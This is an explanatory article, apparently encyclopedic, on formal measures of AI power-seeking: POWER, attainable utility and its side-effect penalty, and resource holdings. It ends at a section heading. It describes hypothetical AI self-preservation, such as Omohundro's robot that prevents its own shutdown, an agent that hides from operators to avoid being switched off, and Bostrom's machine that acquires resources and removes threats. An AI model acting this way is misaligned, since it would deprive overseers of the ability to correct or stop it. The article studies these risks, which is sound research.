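# Three formal measures of an AI agent's power: average optimal value, attainable utility and resource holdings

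## What it means to measure an agent's power

In AI safety research, *power-seeking* means behaviour by which an artificial agent gains or keeps the means to influence what happens later, such as avoiding shutdown, accumulating money or computing time, or keeping its options open. Several well-known arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic depend on the claim that agents with very different goals would all behave this way. Proving or refuting this claim requires specifying which quantity increases when an agent seeks power. Researchers have proposed at least three such quantities, and an action that increases one does not always increase the others.

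*Average optimal value* is how well an agent could do from its current state, averaged over a large collection of possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, use it in theorems about how optimal agents tend to behave. *Attainable utility* is how well the agent could do at one particular goal. Alexander Turner had earlier used it in a proposal for limiting an agent's side effects. As he explained on the AI safety podcast AXRP, the agent is penalised for changing how well it could do at goals other than its own. *Resource holdings* are the agent's stock of something tradeable, such as money or energy. Coherence arguments use this measure, starting from the observation that an agent with inconsistent preferences can lose resources and get nothing in return. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, infers from this that self-improving systems will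 remove their inconsistencies.

It is easy to switch from one quantity to another without noticing. Turner and colleagues prove results about average optimal value and about keeping options open. They then conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". That may be true, but it is a claim about resource holdings, which the proofs don't cover.

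### States, actions and value

Average optimal value and attainable utility use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The field's standard model is the *Markov decision process*, in which an agent acts step by step in an environment.

The *states* are the situations the agent can be in. A cleaning robot in a small flat, for example, might have four states: hall, kitchen, study and off. The *actions* are the choices open to it in each state. In the hall the robot can wait, enter the kitchen, enter the study or switch itself off. In the kitchen or study it can wait or go back to the hall, and once off it stays off. The *transition function*, $T$, gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. If the kitchen door sticks one time in ten, "enter the kitchen" leads to the kitchen with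 probability 0.9 and leaves the robot in the hall with probability 0.1. The calculations below assume that the doors always work. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

A *policy*, $\pi$, is a rule that picks an action in every state, for example "from the study go to the hall, from the hall go to the kitchen, then wait". A *reward function*, $R$, represents a goal by giving each state a number. If the goal is to be in the kitchen, the kitchen gets 1 and every other state gets 0. The *discount factor*, $\gamma$, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards, which are multiplied by $\gamma$ once for each step of delay. A reward of 1 that is three steps away counts for about 0.73 if $\gamma = 0.9$ but only 0.001 if $\gamma = 0.1$, where rewards beyond the next step barely matter.

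The *optimal value* of a state, $V^*$, is the most discounted reward the agent could collect from there under one reward function:

$$V^*_R(s)=\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big]$$

If the robot's goal is to be in the kitchen and it starts there, it can stay forever and collect 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, which is the optimal value. From the hall, one step away, it collects nothing on the first step, so the optimal value is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The optimal value is 8.1 from the study, which is two steps away, and 0 if the robot is off.

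A related quantity, $Q^*$, is the value of taking one given action now and acting optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*_R(s,a)=R(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*_R(s')$$

When the robot is in the hall and has the kitchen goal, $Q^*$ is 9 for entering the kitchen, 8.1 for waiting, 7.29 for entering the study and 0 for switching off. An optimal policy enters the kitchen because that action has the largest $Q^*$, which equals $V^*$ of the hall.

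The same sums for four goals, each of which rewards a single state, give these optimal values at $\gamma = 0.9$:

| Robot is in | Goal: hall | Goal: kitchen | Goal: study | Goal: off | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9.25 |
| Kitchen | 9 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Study | 9 | 8.1 | 10 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2.5 |

Attainable utility, when the agent acts optimally, is a single entry in one of the goal columns. Average optimal value is the last column, and it depends on which goals are averaged and how much weight each one gets. If all the weight is on the "off" goal, the off state has the highest average. POWER, the measure that Turner and colleagues finally adopt, is a normalised version of this average with the reward of the starting state removed. The table doesn't include resource holdings. To count them, one would have to add a battery or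 a bank balance to the model and read the number off the state.

Turner and colleagues define power-seeking by comparing actions. One action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have, in expectation, at least as much power. The term therefore describes a choice between two actions, and only loosely a character trait. When a robot leaves the kitchen for the hall, its value in the last column rises from 8.8 to 9.25, then falls as soon as it enters the study.

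Representing a goal as a reward function is a modelling choice, and an unreliable one for trained systems. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of an agent meant to see red forever. That reward is simple to specify with a webcam, but the trained system might do something else. The formalism describes what would be best for a given goal, but not which goal, if any, a real system has.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

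The usual reason to expect any of these quantities to rise is the *instrumental convergence thesis*, the idea that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same means. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), a conference paper that appeared in print in 2008, is its forerunner. Omohundro argued there that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In the talk based on the paper, Omohundro gave the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so being turned off is very bad by its own standard, and it will act to prevent that. It will also try to acquire space, time, matter and free energy, because having more of these helps with almost any goal, including chess.

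Bostrom (2012) gave the instrumental convergence thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. He argues that certain intermediate aims would make an agent more likely to succeed at almost any final goal, in many different circumstances, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". He lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. Even an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources without limit if doing so had no downside, since it could always use them to check the paperclips again. But an agent may find that acquiring more isn't worth the effort if it lacks easy ways to gather or use resources, or if it faces rivals of similar strength. Bostrom also dislikes the word "drive", since filing a tax return is a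 fairly convergent goal among people, but they have no drive to do it.

The word "implying" in Bostrom's formulation marks a weak inference between two claims, which Thorstad (2026) separates in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *Goal Realization* is the claim that certain things would raise the chance of achieving many goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the claim that many intelligent agents would pursue those things. The second claim does not follow from the first whenever an agent cares about several things at once. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. A defender could reply that an artificial agent might have no such scruples, but that is a further premise about the agent's goals, which the usefulness of money does not establish.

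Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that these founding statements almost never use the word "power". Later writers grouped survival, information, resources and the rest under that term, reasoning that each increases what an agent can do. That is plausible, but it replaces a list of fairly concrete things with one abstract concept, which then needs a definition.

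### Ability and possession

The political theorist Steven Lukes writes in Circus Bazaar that power, in its most basic sense, is the capacity of some source to produce effects. Turner and colleagues start from a similar view, the *dispositional* view, which defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent can have an ability without using it. Someone with a car, a full tank and a free weekend can drive to the coast, even if they stay home. Turner points out that the French word *pouvoir* means both "to be able" and "power".

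Optimal value measures what the agent could get from a state, regardless of what it will do there, because the formula for $V^*$ takes the maximum over every policy the agent could follow.

The other everyday notion treats power as a possession, something one has a quantity of, like land, votes or cash. Possessions are appealing as a measure largely because they are far easier to observe than abilities. But what someone can do with a possession depends on their circumstances. A suitcase of banknotes is worth very little on a desert island, and the same sum buys more influence in a village where everyone else is poor than in one where everyone is rich. Resources are therefore not the same thing as power, though treating them as the same does little harm where a given amount reliably provides about the same ability. How well resources measure an AI agent's power depends largely on whether this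 condition holds for the agent.

Defining power as ability also has a problem. Turner and colleagues observe that there is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery, because you don't know which policy that is. A measure that assumes optimal behaviour treats the agent as if it had that knowledge, so it overstates the power of any agent that hasn't yet learned how its environment works.

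Definitions of power also differ in whose goals count. Power can mean an agent's ability to bring about what it wants, or its ability to bring about a wide range of things, whatever it wants. Tarsney argues that only the second, goal-neutral reading can help predict the behavior of an agent whose final goals are unknown, because a goal-relative measure would require knowing those goals first. For other purposes, the goal-relative reading is better. An agent that has become very good at exactly one thing may score low on an average over all goals, but that low score doesn't show the agent is safe if that one thing is harmful enough.

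### Three tests

A measure of power has three jobs to do in an argument about AI risk, and each gives a test.

A measure of power has to rank situations sensibly. A tied-up person should have less power than a free one, and a destroyed agent less than one that still runs. This is hard to achieve. An older formal measure, *empowerment*, is how much information an agent's actions carry about what it will observe $n$ steps later. In a simple deterministic world, this is the logarithm of the number of observations the agent can reach. Turner and colleagues construct a small environment in which a state's empowerment alternates depending on whether $n$ is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as $n$ grows. A sensible ranking may also leave some pairs of situations unranked. On Tarsney's account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes,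 and most real choices open some possibilities while closing others. He proves that no notion of power that random agents would tend to pursue can rank every pair of options. Any measure that assigns a number to everything therefore relies on something extra, such as a weighting of goals or a set of prices, whose source can be questioned.

A measure of power should also be a quantity that goal-directed agents tend to increase, and showing that they do should take some work. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whom Tarsney quotes, complains that some definitions make the result automatic: if power just means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then power is useful by definition. Under the definitions that Turner and colleagues use, the claim that agents tend to seek power could be false. On AXRP, Turner imagines an agent that can teleport anywhere on Earth except one spot,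 and could spend a step upgrading its teleporter to reach that spot as well. The upgrade adds to its power, but for nearly every destination the best plan is to skip the upgrade and go straight there.

The remaining test is whether an increase in the measure signals danger to people, which is why most of those who write about power-seeking care about it. Turner's own reason is that the familiar worry about imperfect objectives, that optimising a proxy gives you less of what you wanted, explains why things might go somewhat badly but not why everyone might die. An agent that takes control away from people would explain it. Bostrom's example is a machine that only wants to calculate the digits of pi and so has reason to acquire unlimited matter and remove threats. Thorstad replies that the formal notion falls well short of that outcome, since being in a better position to achieve your goals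 is harmless if your goals are to drink green tea or save the whales. The argument needs *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, the claim that many agents would pursue such means to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues concede part of this, writing that they do not yet formally understand when, or why, seeking POWER tends to disempower others. The definitions show the difficulty, because optimal value, its average and a stock of resources are all facts about the agent and its surroundings, which include people only if someone models them as part of the environment.

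## Average optimal value across many goals

The last column of the robot's table averages four goals with equal weight. The general definition replaces them with any probability distribution over reward functions, written $\mathcal{D}$:

$$V^*_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big]$$

The average optimal value of a state $s$ is the most discounted reward an agent could collect from $s$, averaged over goals drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The agent chooses its policy after learning its goal, so a state scores well when it lets the agent follow different policies for different goals. If a state has only one possible future, its score is the average value of that future across goals. Rewards must be bounded, because otherwise the average may not exist.

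### From average optimal value to POWER

Turner and colleagues start from this quantity but find two faults in it as a measure of power.

One problem with average optimal value is that it includes the reward for the agent's starting state, which the agent did not choose. Suppose a carpeted waiting room and a bare one open onto the same corridor, and the agent has to leave at once. If the average reward across goals in $\mathcal{D}$ is 0.9 for the carpeted room and 0.1 for the bare one, the carpeted room's average optimal value is 0.8 higher, even though the agent can do exactly the same things from either room.

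The other fault is that average optimal value usually grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The discount weights $1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma=0.99$. Even the switched-off robot, which can do nothing, has its average optimal value rise from 2.5 to 25. So the measure has no finite value for an agent that cares about the distant future as much as about tomorrow.

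POWER removes both faults:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the starting state's reward. The remaining rewards begin one step later, with weights $\gamma, \gamma^2, \gamma^3, \dots$ that add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The factor in front rescales those weights to add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, from the next step onwards, for an agent that acts optimally for each goal. It lies between the lowest and highest possible reward and has a well-defined limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

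For the robot at $\gamma=0.9$, the factor is 1/9, and each state's own reward averages 0.25 over the four goals. The hall's POWER is therefore (9.25 − 0.25)/9 = 1, compared with 0.95 for the kitchen and the study and 0.25 for the off state. The hall's score is the highest possible, because POWER can't exceed the average, over goals, of the best reward in any state, which is 1 here. A state reaches that ceiling if the agent can get from it to every state in one step and can stay in every state once there.

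The small gap between hall and kitchen is typical. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. Here the limit is 0.1 and the gap is 0.05. A patient agent's POWER therefore hardly changes when it moves between places it can easily return to. Large differences come from moves it can't undo, such as switching off.

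### A dead end, a free choice and something in between

The standard example in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* has eight states. The agent starts at a junction, from which it can enter a left room, a right room or a shutdown state, and it can never return to the junction. Each room has an entry state, a lower state and an upper state. In the right room, the agent can stay in the lower or the upper state indefinitely. In the left room, it can stay in the lower state, but from the upper state it must return to the lower one. Each state has an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1.

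In the shutdown state, the agent receives the same reward on every step, whatever it does. The state's POWER is therefore the mean of one uniform draw, which is 1/2.

From the lower right state the agent can stay put or move up and stay there, so it gets the better of two draws. The larger of two draws is below $x$ only if both are, which has probability $x^2$. The expected maximum is therefore

$$\int_0^1 (1-x^2)\,dx=\frac{2}{3}$$

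The same calculation gives $n/(n+1)$ for a free choice among $n$ resting places, which is 3/4 for three places and about 0.91 for ten. Each additional option adds less than the one before.

The lower left state is more interesting. If its own reward is the higher of the two, the agent stays. If the upper state's reward is higher, the best the agent can do is alternate, so it collects the better reward on steps 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the lower state's reward on steps 2, 4, 6. Either way, the odd steps pay the maximum of two draws, worth 2/3 on average, and the even steps pay a single draw, worth 1/2. Each even step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the odd step before it, so

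$$\text{POWER}(\text{lower left})=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}\gamma}{1+\gamma}$$

This is about 0.61 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.59 at $\gamma=0.9$, and it approaches 7/12 (about 0.583) as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For every discount factor strictly between 0 and 1, the state ranks between the dead end and the free choice, which is the order one would want.

Patience can also increase POWER. Suppose one door leads to a dead end and another to a corridor with two more dead ends beyond it. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 0 only compares the rewards of the first dead end and the corridor, so its POWER is 2/3. An agent with $\gamma$ close to 1 cares about where it ends up and can choose among all three dead ends, so its POWER is 3/4. Because POWER can differ within the same building, a claim about an agent's POWER is incomplete without a discount factor.

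### Which distribution?

All these numbers come from one distribution over goals. As with the robot, putting all the weight on the goal of being shut down reverses the ranking, giving the shutdown state POWER 1 and the lower right state POWER 0. Turner and colleagues point out that this leaves unclear in what sense a dead end has less power.

Starting from any distribution, they form every distribution that results from reassigning the rewards among the states, and call this collection its *orbit*. Then they count how many members of the orbit give one state strictly more POWER and how many give the other more. For example, the goal of being shut down has eight members in its orbit, one for each state that could carry the reward of 1. The shutdown state has more POWER in one case, when the reward is on itself. The lower right state has more in two, when the reward is on the lower or the upper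 right state. In the other five cases they tie because neither state can reach the reward.

The general result, Proposition 6.6, compares the futures available from two states. A future here is a record of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state under a given policy. Some futures are never uniquely best for any goal. For instance, alternating between the two resting places in the right room can't beat staying in the better one. State A *contains a copy* of state B's futures if swapping some pairs of states and leaving the others alone turns every future from B that is uniquely best for some goal into a future available from A. In that case, for every discount factor and every distribution with bounded rewards, at least as many members of the orbit give A more POWER than B as give B more POWER than A. If A has another uniquely best future outside the copy, the same claim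 with A and B swapped is false.

The proof works by pairing distributions. If a distribution gives the lower left state more POWER than the lower right, swapping the rewards of the two left states with those of their counterparts on the right produces a distribution that favours the lower right state. Each distribution that favours the lower left state therefore has its own partner that favours the lower right, so those favouring the lower left can't be in the majority.

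"Most" overstates the guarantee, which allows ties and narrow margins. If a single state carries the reward, the lower left and lower right states win two cases each. If two states carry a reward of 1, there are 28 ways to place the rewards, and for discount factors strictly between 0 and 1 the lower right state wins 11, the lower left wins 9 and the remaining 8 are ties. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, reassigning them among states does not change their distribution. The orbit then has one member, and the count reduces to a single inequality, like the one between 1/2 and 2/3.

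The condition is also hard to meet. Two wings of a building with corridors of different lengths won't match state by state, even if one wing has many more rooms. In the limit $\gamma=1$, Turner and colleagues need a weaker condition because they compare only the long-run patterns the agent can settle into, so corridor length doesn't matter. The counts also hold for only one pair of states at a time. The distributions on which shutdown has less POWER than the left room may differ from those on which the left room has less than the right, so the full ranking may not hold for most of an orbit.

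A count is also weak evidence of likelihood unless the members of the orbit are about equally plausible, and often they aren't. As the paper notes, AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad extends the point with an example in which he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have been one. If blackmail is added at −150 and murder at −500, some crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four numbers, yet his chance of becoming a criminal has not gone up. This objection seems right, within limits. Permutations can't establish which goals training will produce, though they do show that a ranking isn't an artefact of one handpicked distribution.

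Treating all outcomes impartially doesn't settle every comparison of power. In a ten-outcome version of Tarsney's example, one option lets the agent rule out a single outcome and face an equal lottery over the other nine. The other option lets it triple the odds of one outcome, to 3/12, leaving 1/12 for each of the others. An agent that is easy to please, with one terrible outcome worth 0 and nine good ones worth 1, gets 1 from the first option and 11/12 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one good outcome and nine bad ones, gets 1/9 and 1/4. If the exceptional outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, both patterns are symmetric, so permuting the outcomes changes nothing. The two averages still rank the options in opposite orders of power.

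### What the agent knows how to do

To avoid crediting lottery players with knowing the winning numbers, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows. They write $\text{pol}(R,\gamma)$ for the policy the agent would actually come up with if its goal were $R$. For discount factors strictly between 0 and 1, their definition amounts to

$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

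If the goal is to win the lottery, pol returns a policy of guessing the numbers, so the player gets credit only for the tiny chance that the guess is right. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the formula gives ordinary POWER.

Their illustration has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. On the right, one action leads to outcome 3, one leads to outcome 4, and the rest lead to outcome 5. Each outcome is permanent. An agent that explores by trying actions at random will soon find outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but has almost no chance of finding outcome 3 or 4.

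With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=1$, the scores are:

| What the agent knows | At the start | After going left | After going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach outcomes 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| How to reach all five outcomes | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

An agent that knows three outcomes has more power on the left, where it can choose between two of them, than on the right, where it has only outcome 5. Ordinary POWER, shown in the bottom row, is higher on the right. It also leaves out the power an agent can gain by learning, without moving, which the first column shows.

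This answers the lottery objection, but it makes the measure much harder to apply. Ordinary POWER requires a model of the environment and a distribution of goals. The version for bounded agents also requires knowing what the particular agent would do under every goal in the distribution, including goals it doesn't have. For a trained system, nobody can work that out from the environment alone.

### Steering and luck

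Oberman (2026) raises a different objection in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, which studies how people can lose control to an AI that only gives advice. He wants a measure of power to track "steering, not luck", meaning the ability to change outcomes, however good they already are. He argues that POWER fails this test because a state that gives the agent high reward regardless of its actions has high POWER, even though the agent can't steer anything.

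In the two-room example, suppose the shutdown state's reward is uniform between 0.8 and 1, while every other state's reward stays uniform between 0 and 1. Shutdown now has POWER 0.9, well above the lower right state's 2/3, though the agent still can't do anything there. Subtracting $R(s)$ doesn't fix this, because it removes only the reward for the first step, over which the agent had no control, and in a dead end the agent has no control over any later step either.

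POWER is the sum of two parts. The first is the best average value the agent could get by committing to one policy before learning its goal. The second is the extra value it gains by fitting its policy to the goal after learning it. Only the second part depends on having a choice. In the altered example, POWER is 0.9 + 0 at shutdown and 1/2 + 1/6 at the lower right state.

If every state has the same expected reward, the first part is the same everywhere, because POWER's weights add up to 1 and a policy fixed in advance earns that common average whichever states it visits. Any difference in POWER then comes from the agent's ability to fit its behaviour to its goal. Identically distributed rewards meet this condition, so the scores of 1/2, 7/12 and 2/3 include no luck in Oberman's sense beyond the baseline of 1/2 that every state gets. The objection applies when expected rewards differ between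 states.

Permutation counting gives a partial defence. If the favourable reward distribution is assigned to each of the eight states in turn, shutdown scores higher than the lower right state only when shutdown itself has that distribution. The claim that the right room has more POWER for most permutations therefore still holds, but the score of 0.9 can't be read as the amount of control an agent has. Once there is any real information about an agent's likely goals, expected rewards will almost certainly differ between states.

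Oberman also objects to the measure needing a distribution of goals at all. He describes POWER as one of many ways to turn the set of futures an agent can bring about into a single number, with averaging over goals as the added step that makes this possible.

### Dividing up the world

POWER also depends on what the modeller counts as a separate state. Thorstad shows this with the *Dreamland Problem*. He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states that the agent can never leave, in which each state is one step from all the others. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Proposition 6.6 Dreamland has at least as much POWER as the rooms for most permutations.

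Dreamland doesn't have to be very big to change the scores. With independent uniform rewards, a network of $k$ states scores $k/(k+1)$ at every discount factor. With two kinds of sheep, Dreamland scores 2/3, the same as the right room, and with three it scores higher, at 3/4.

Finer descriptions can also lower scores. Suppose a lamp in each resting place in the right room alternates between on and off at each step, and the modeller treats "lamp on" and "lamp off" as different states with independent rewards. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the value of each resting place approaches the average of two reward draws. Averages vary less than single draws, so the agent gains less from picking the better place. The score falls from 0.667 to about 0.617, even though the agent has the same choice of where to stay.

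The obvious reply is that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. If all the states in Dreamland always carry the same reward, the score goes back to 1/2. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but he points out that it gives up the counting argument, which permutes rewards among the states as if every assignment were equally good. One could require a model to separate two states only when plausible goals would treat them differently. That is reasonable, and careful modellers probably do it already, but it puts an assumption about the agent's goals into the choice of states, where it is easy to miss.

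This difficulty can also affect measures other than POWER. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider equating each possible human goal with a single final state, but reject the idea partly because such goals "would not behave well under world model refinements".

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005, uses no goals. In the eight-state example, if the agent observes the full state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent could be in after $n$ steps. That number is one from the shutdown state, which gives 0 bits, and two from the lower right state, which gives 1 bit.

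The lower left state also scores 1 bit, for every $n$. Although the agent can't stay in the upper left state, it can be there at step $n$ by waiting and moving up at the last step. Empowerment depends only on where the agent can be at a single future step, so it doesn't distinguish being able to visit a state from being able to stay there. That difference accounts for the gap between 7/12 and 2/3 as the agent becomes perfectly patient.

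Turner and colleagues make a similar point with two environments in which the agent passes through an intermediate state on its way to a final one. The two choices are independent in one environment but not in the other, yet empowerment is equal in both for every $n$. Suppose a traveller picks one of two trains and then one of two hotels, where she stays for good. If each train ticket comes with a fixed hotel, she can still end up on either train and in either hotel, so empowerment is 1 bit at each stage, the same as if she could combine them freely. POWER is lower for the fixed packages. With independent uniform rewards and $\gamma=0.5$, it is about 0.617, compared with 0.667 for free combination. The paper acknowledges that one could fix empowerment by measuring the agent's influence over whole sequences of states instead of over a single moment.

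Empowerment handles luck better than POWER does, because a dead end scores 0 bits however pleasant it is. Oberman accordingly finds that empowerment passes both tests that POWER fails, since it needs no distribution of goals and it measures steering. He still rejects it as his main measure because it has no connection to reward, so a person's loss of empowerment doesn't show how much of what they want they can still get. Empowerment also has the full Dreamland problem. If the agent can tell 1,024 kinds of sheep apart and choose among them, Dreamland scores 10 bits against 1 bit for the right room, and there is no reward function under which the sheep don't matter.

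## Attainable utility for particular goals

*Attainable utility* is how well an agent could do at one particular goal from its current state. POWER, by contrast, combines many goals into one number, and empowerment doesn't use goals at all. If the agent acts optimally, its attainable utility is the optimal value $V^*_R(s)$. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) uses "attainable utility" and "optimal value" as synonyms. The goal columns of the cleaning robot's table list attainable utilities.

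Attainable utility measures how well an agent could achieve a goal, rather than how well it has done so far. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post where he first built a safety method on the idea, Turner contrasts how many dollars someone has with how many more they could get within a year by acting optimally. For example, a newly qualified surgeon may have no savings but excellent earning prospects.

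### One event, many agents

In *Reframing Impact*, Turner, posting as TurnTrout (2019), argues that things seem like a big deal to people when they change how well people expect to be able to get what they want. A single event can make some agents more able to achieve their goals and others less able. When a flood covers a forest, the deer become less able to survive there and the fish more able. Turner calls the attainable utilities for all the different goals, taken together, the *attainable utility landscape*. Some events change only a small part of it. A fire in a stamp collection matters to stamp collectors, while a long power cut sets back almost everyone in the area, whatever their goals.

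Turner thinks it would be a mistake to measure physical change instead, for example by counting broken objects or displaced particles. Rearranging a group of stars that nobody could ever reach would be an enormous physical change but make no difference to anyone's prospects, while losing your sight is a tiny physical change that affects nearly everything you might want to do. He also argues that our sense of what matters doesn't depend on our theory of what things are made of. A $20,000 bonus feels the same to someone who has never heard of atoms, whereas a count of changed objects depends on what the counter treats as an object.

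In the comments on *Attainable Utility Theory*, a post in the series, one reader found it hard to see how the claim could avoid being a tautology. Turner agreed that it is one, but said it was still worth stating because almost all earlier work on the subject had measured disruption to the environment instead. Another reader imagined an unreachable alien planet whose joys and sufferings exactly cancel out by our standards. Destroying it would change nobody's attainable utility, yet its destruction felt like a big deal to that reader. Turner replied that to him it felt only like learning a fact. Comparing feelings won't settle this disagreement, but the safety method relies only on the weaker claim that a machine should leave people able to get what they want.

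### Attainable utility preservation

*Attainable utility preservation* (AUP) addresses the problem that designers can rarely list everything an agent should not do. For example, a reward for crossing a room may not include penalties for breaking a vase, hurting the cat or damaging the wiring. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) propose penalizing the agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. They hope that an agent that stays able to pursue many goals will also stay able to pursue the one its designers should have specified, so that the designers can still correct it.

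The designer first chooses a set of $N$ *auxiliary* reward functions, $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which serve only as measuring instruments. For each one, the agent works out $Q^*$ for the action it is considering and $Q^*$ for doing nothing, written $\varnothing$. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|Q^*_{R_i}(s,a)-Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

This number depends on the units of the auxiliary rewards, so the designer divides it by a scale. One option is the total the agent could attain if it did nothing now:

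$$\text{Scale}(s)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}Q^*_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)$$

The agent then pursues its task reward minus the scaled penalty:

$$\text{AUP reward}=\text{task reward}-\lambda\times\frac{\text{Penalty}}{\text{Scale}}$$

The weight $\lambda$ sets how cautious the agent is. Roughly, it expresses how badly the designers think they may have specified the task.

The absolute value means that the agent is penalized for gains in ability as well as losses. Although nobody minds a robot becoming better at the right goal, penalizing gains discourages the agent from evading shutdown. If it expects its operators to switch it off, hiding from them would leave it better able to pursue nearly every auxiliary goal than doing nothing would. A penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

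### A robot and a vase

Suppose a robot stands at the near door of a room with a vase in the middle. It can walk straight to the far door in one step, which permanently breaks the vase, or go around by the side wall in two steps. It can return by either route and wait anywhere. The task gives a one-time reward of 1 when the robot reaches the far door, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. The three auxiliary goals are for the vase to be whole, for the robot to be at the near door, and for the robot to be at the far door. Each gives a reward of 1 for every step in which it is satisfied.

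| At the near door | Wait | Straight on | Round by the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Q^*$ for "vase whole" | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| $Q^*$ for "at near door" | 10 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| $Q^*$ for "at far door" | 8.1 | 9 | 8.1 |
| Penalty | 0 | 10.8 | 0.9 |
| Penalty ÷ scale (28.1) | 0 | 0.384 | 0.032 |

The second step of the detour, from the wall to the far door, adds a scaled penalty of 0.034. With $\lambda=0$, the robot walks straight through the vase, because the straight route is worth 1 and the detour, which arrives a step later, is worth 0.9. With $\lambda=0.67$, the straight route is worth 0.74 and the detour 0.86, so the robot goes round. The robot switches to the detour at $\lambda\approx0.31$. When $\lambda$ is above about 14, even the detour's penalty exceeds its reward, so the robot stays where it is.

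Nearly all the penalty for the straight route comes from the broken vase. The other two goals change by only 0.9 each, because the robot can walk back. Turner and colleagues prove a general bound on such changes. If an agent can get from one state to another with certainty in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its attainable utility for any goal differs between the two states by at most $(1-\gamma^{k})/(1-\gamma)$, where $k$ is the larger of $k_1$ and $k_2$. The bound is 1 for a one-step move that the agent can undo in one step, but the difference can reach 10 at this discount factor if the agent can never undo the move.

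The robot's behavior depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary goals. Without "vase whole", the straight route incurs a slightly smaller penalty than the detour, and the robot breaks the vase at every $\lambda$ low enough for it to move. *Towards a New Impact Measure* includes a theorem, called "no free attainable utility", that an action can't change an agent's ability to achieve its own goal without also changing its ability to achieve some other goal. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure, because it covers every computable goal, while a designer can only use a few, and the affected goal may not be among them.

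Turner proposes drawing the auxiliary rewards at random. The room has six states, since the robot can be in three places with the vase whole or broken. If each state gets an independent random reward, the best state for half of all goals is one in which the vase is whole, and breaking the vase permanently cuts the robot off from that state. Random goals can therefore protect a vase that no designer thought of, but only if the model's states distinguish a whole vase from a broken one. The choice of states thus matters here, as it does for POWER.

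Scaling can also make the penalty depend on a constant added to the rewards. Adding 1 to every auxiliary reward doesn't change what the agent would do for those goals, and it leaves the unscaled penalty at 10.8. But it adds 10 to each $Q^*$, so the scale rises from 28.1 to 58.1 and the scaled penalty for breaking the vase falls by about half. Turner and colleagues show that the problem disappears if the scale is instead the penalty for some mild reference action. Turner originally suggested making one paperclip as that action.

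### The link to POWER

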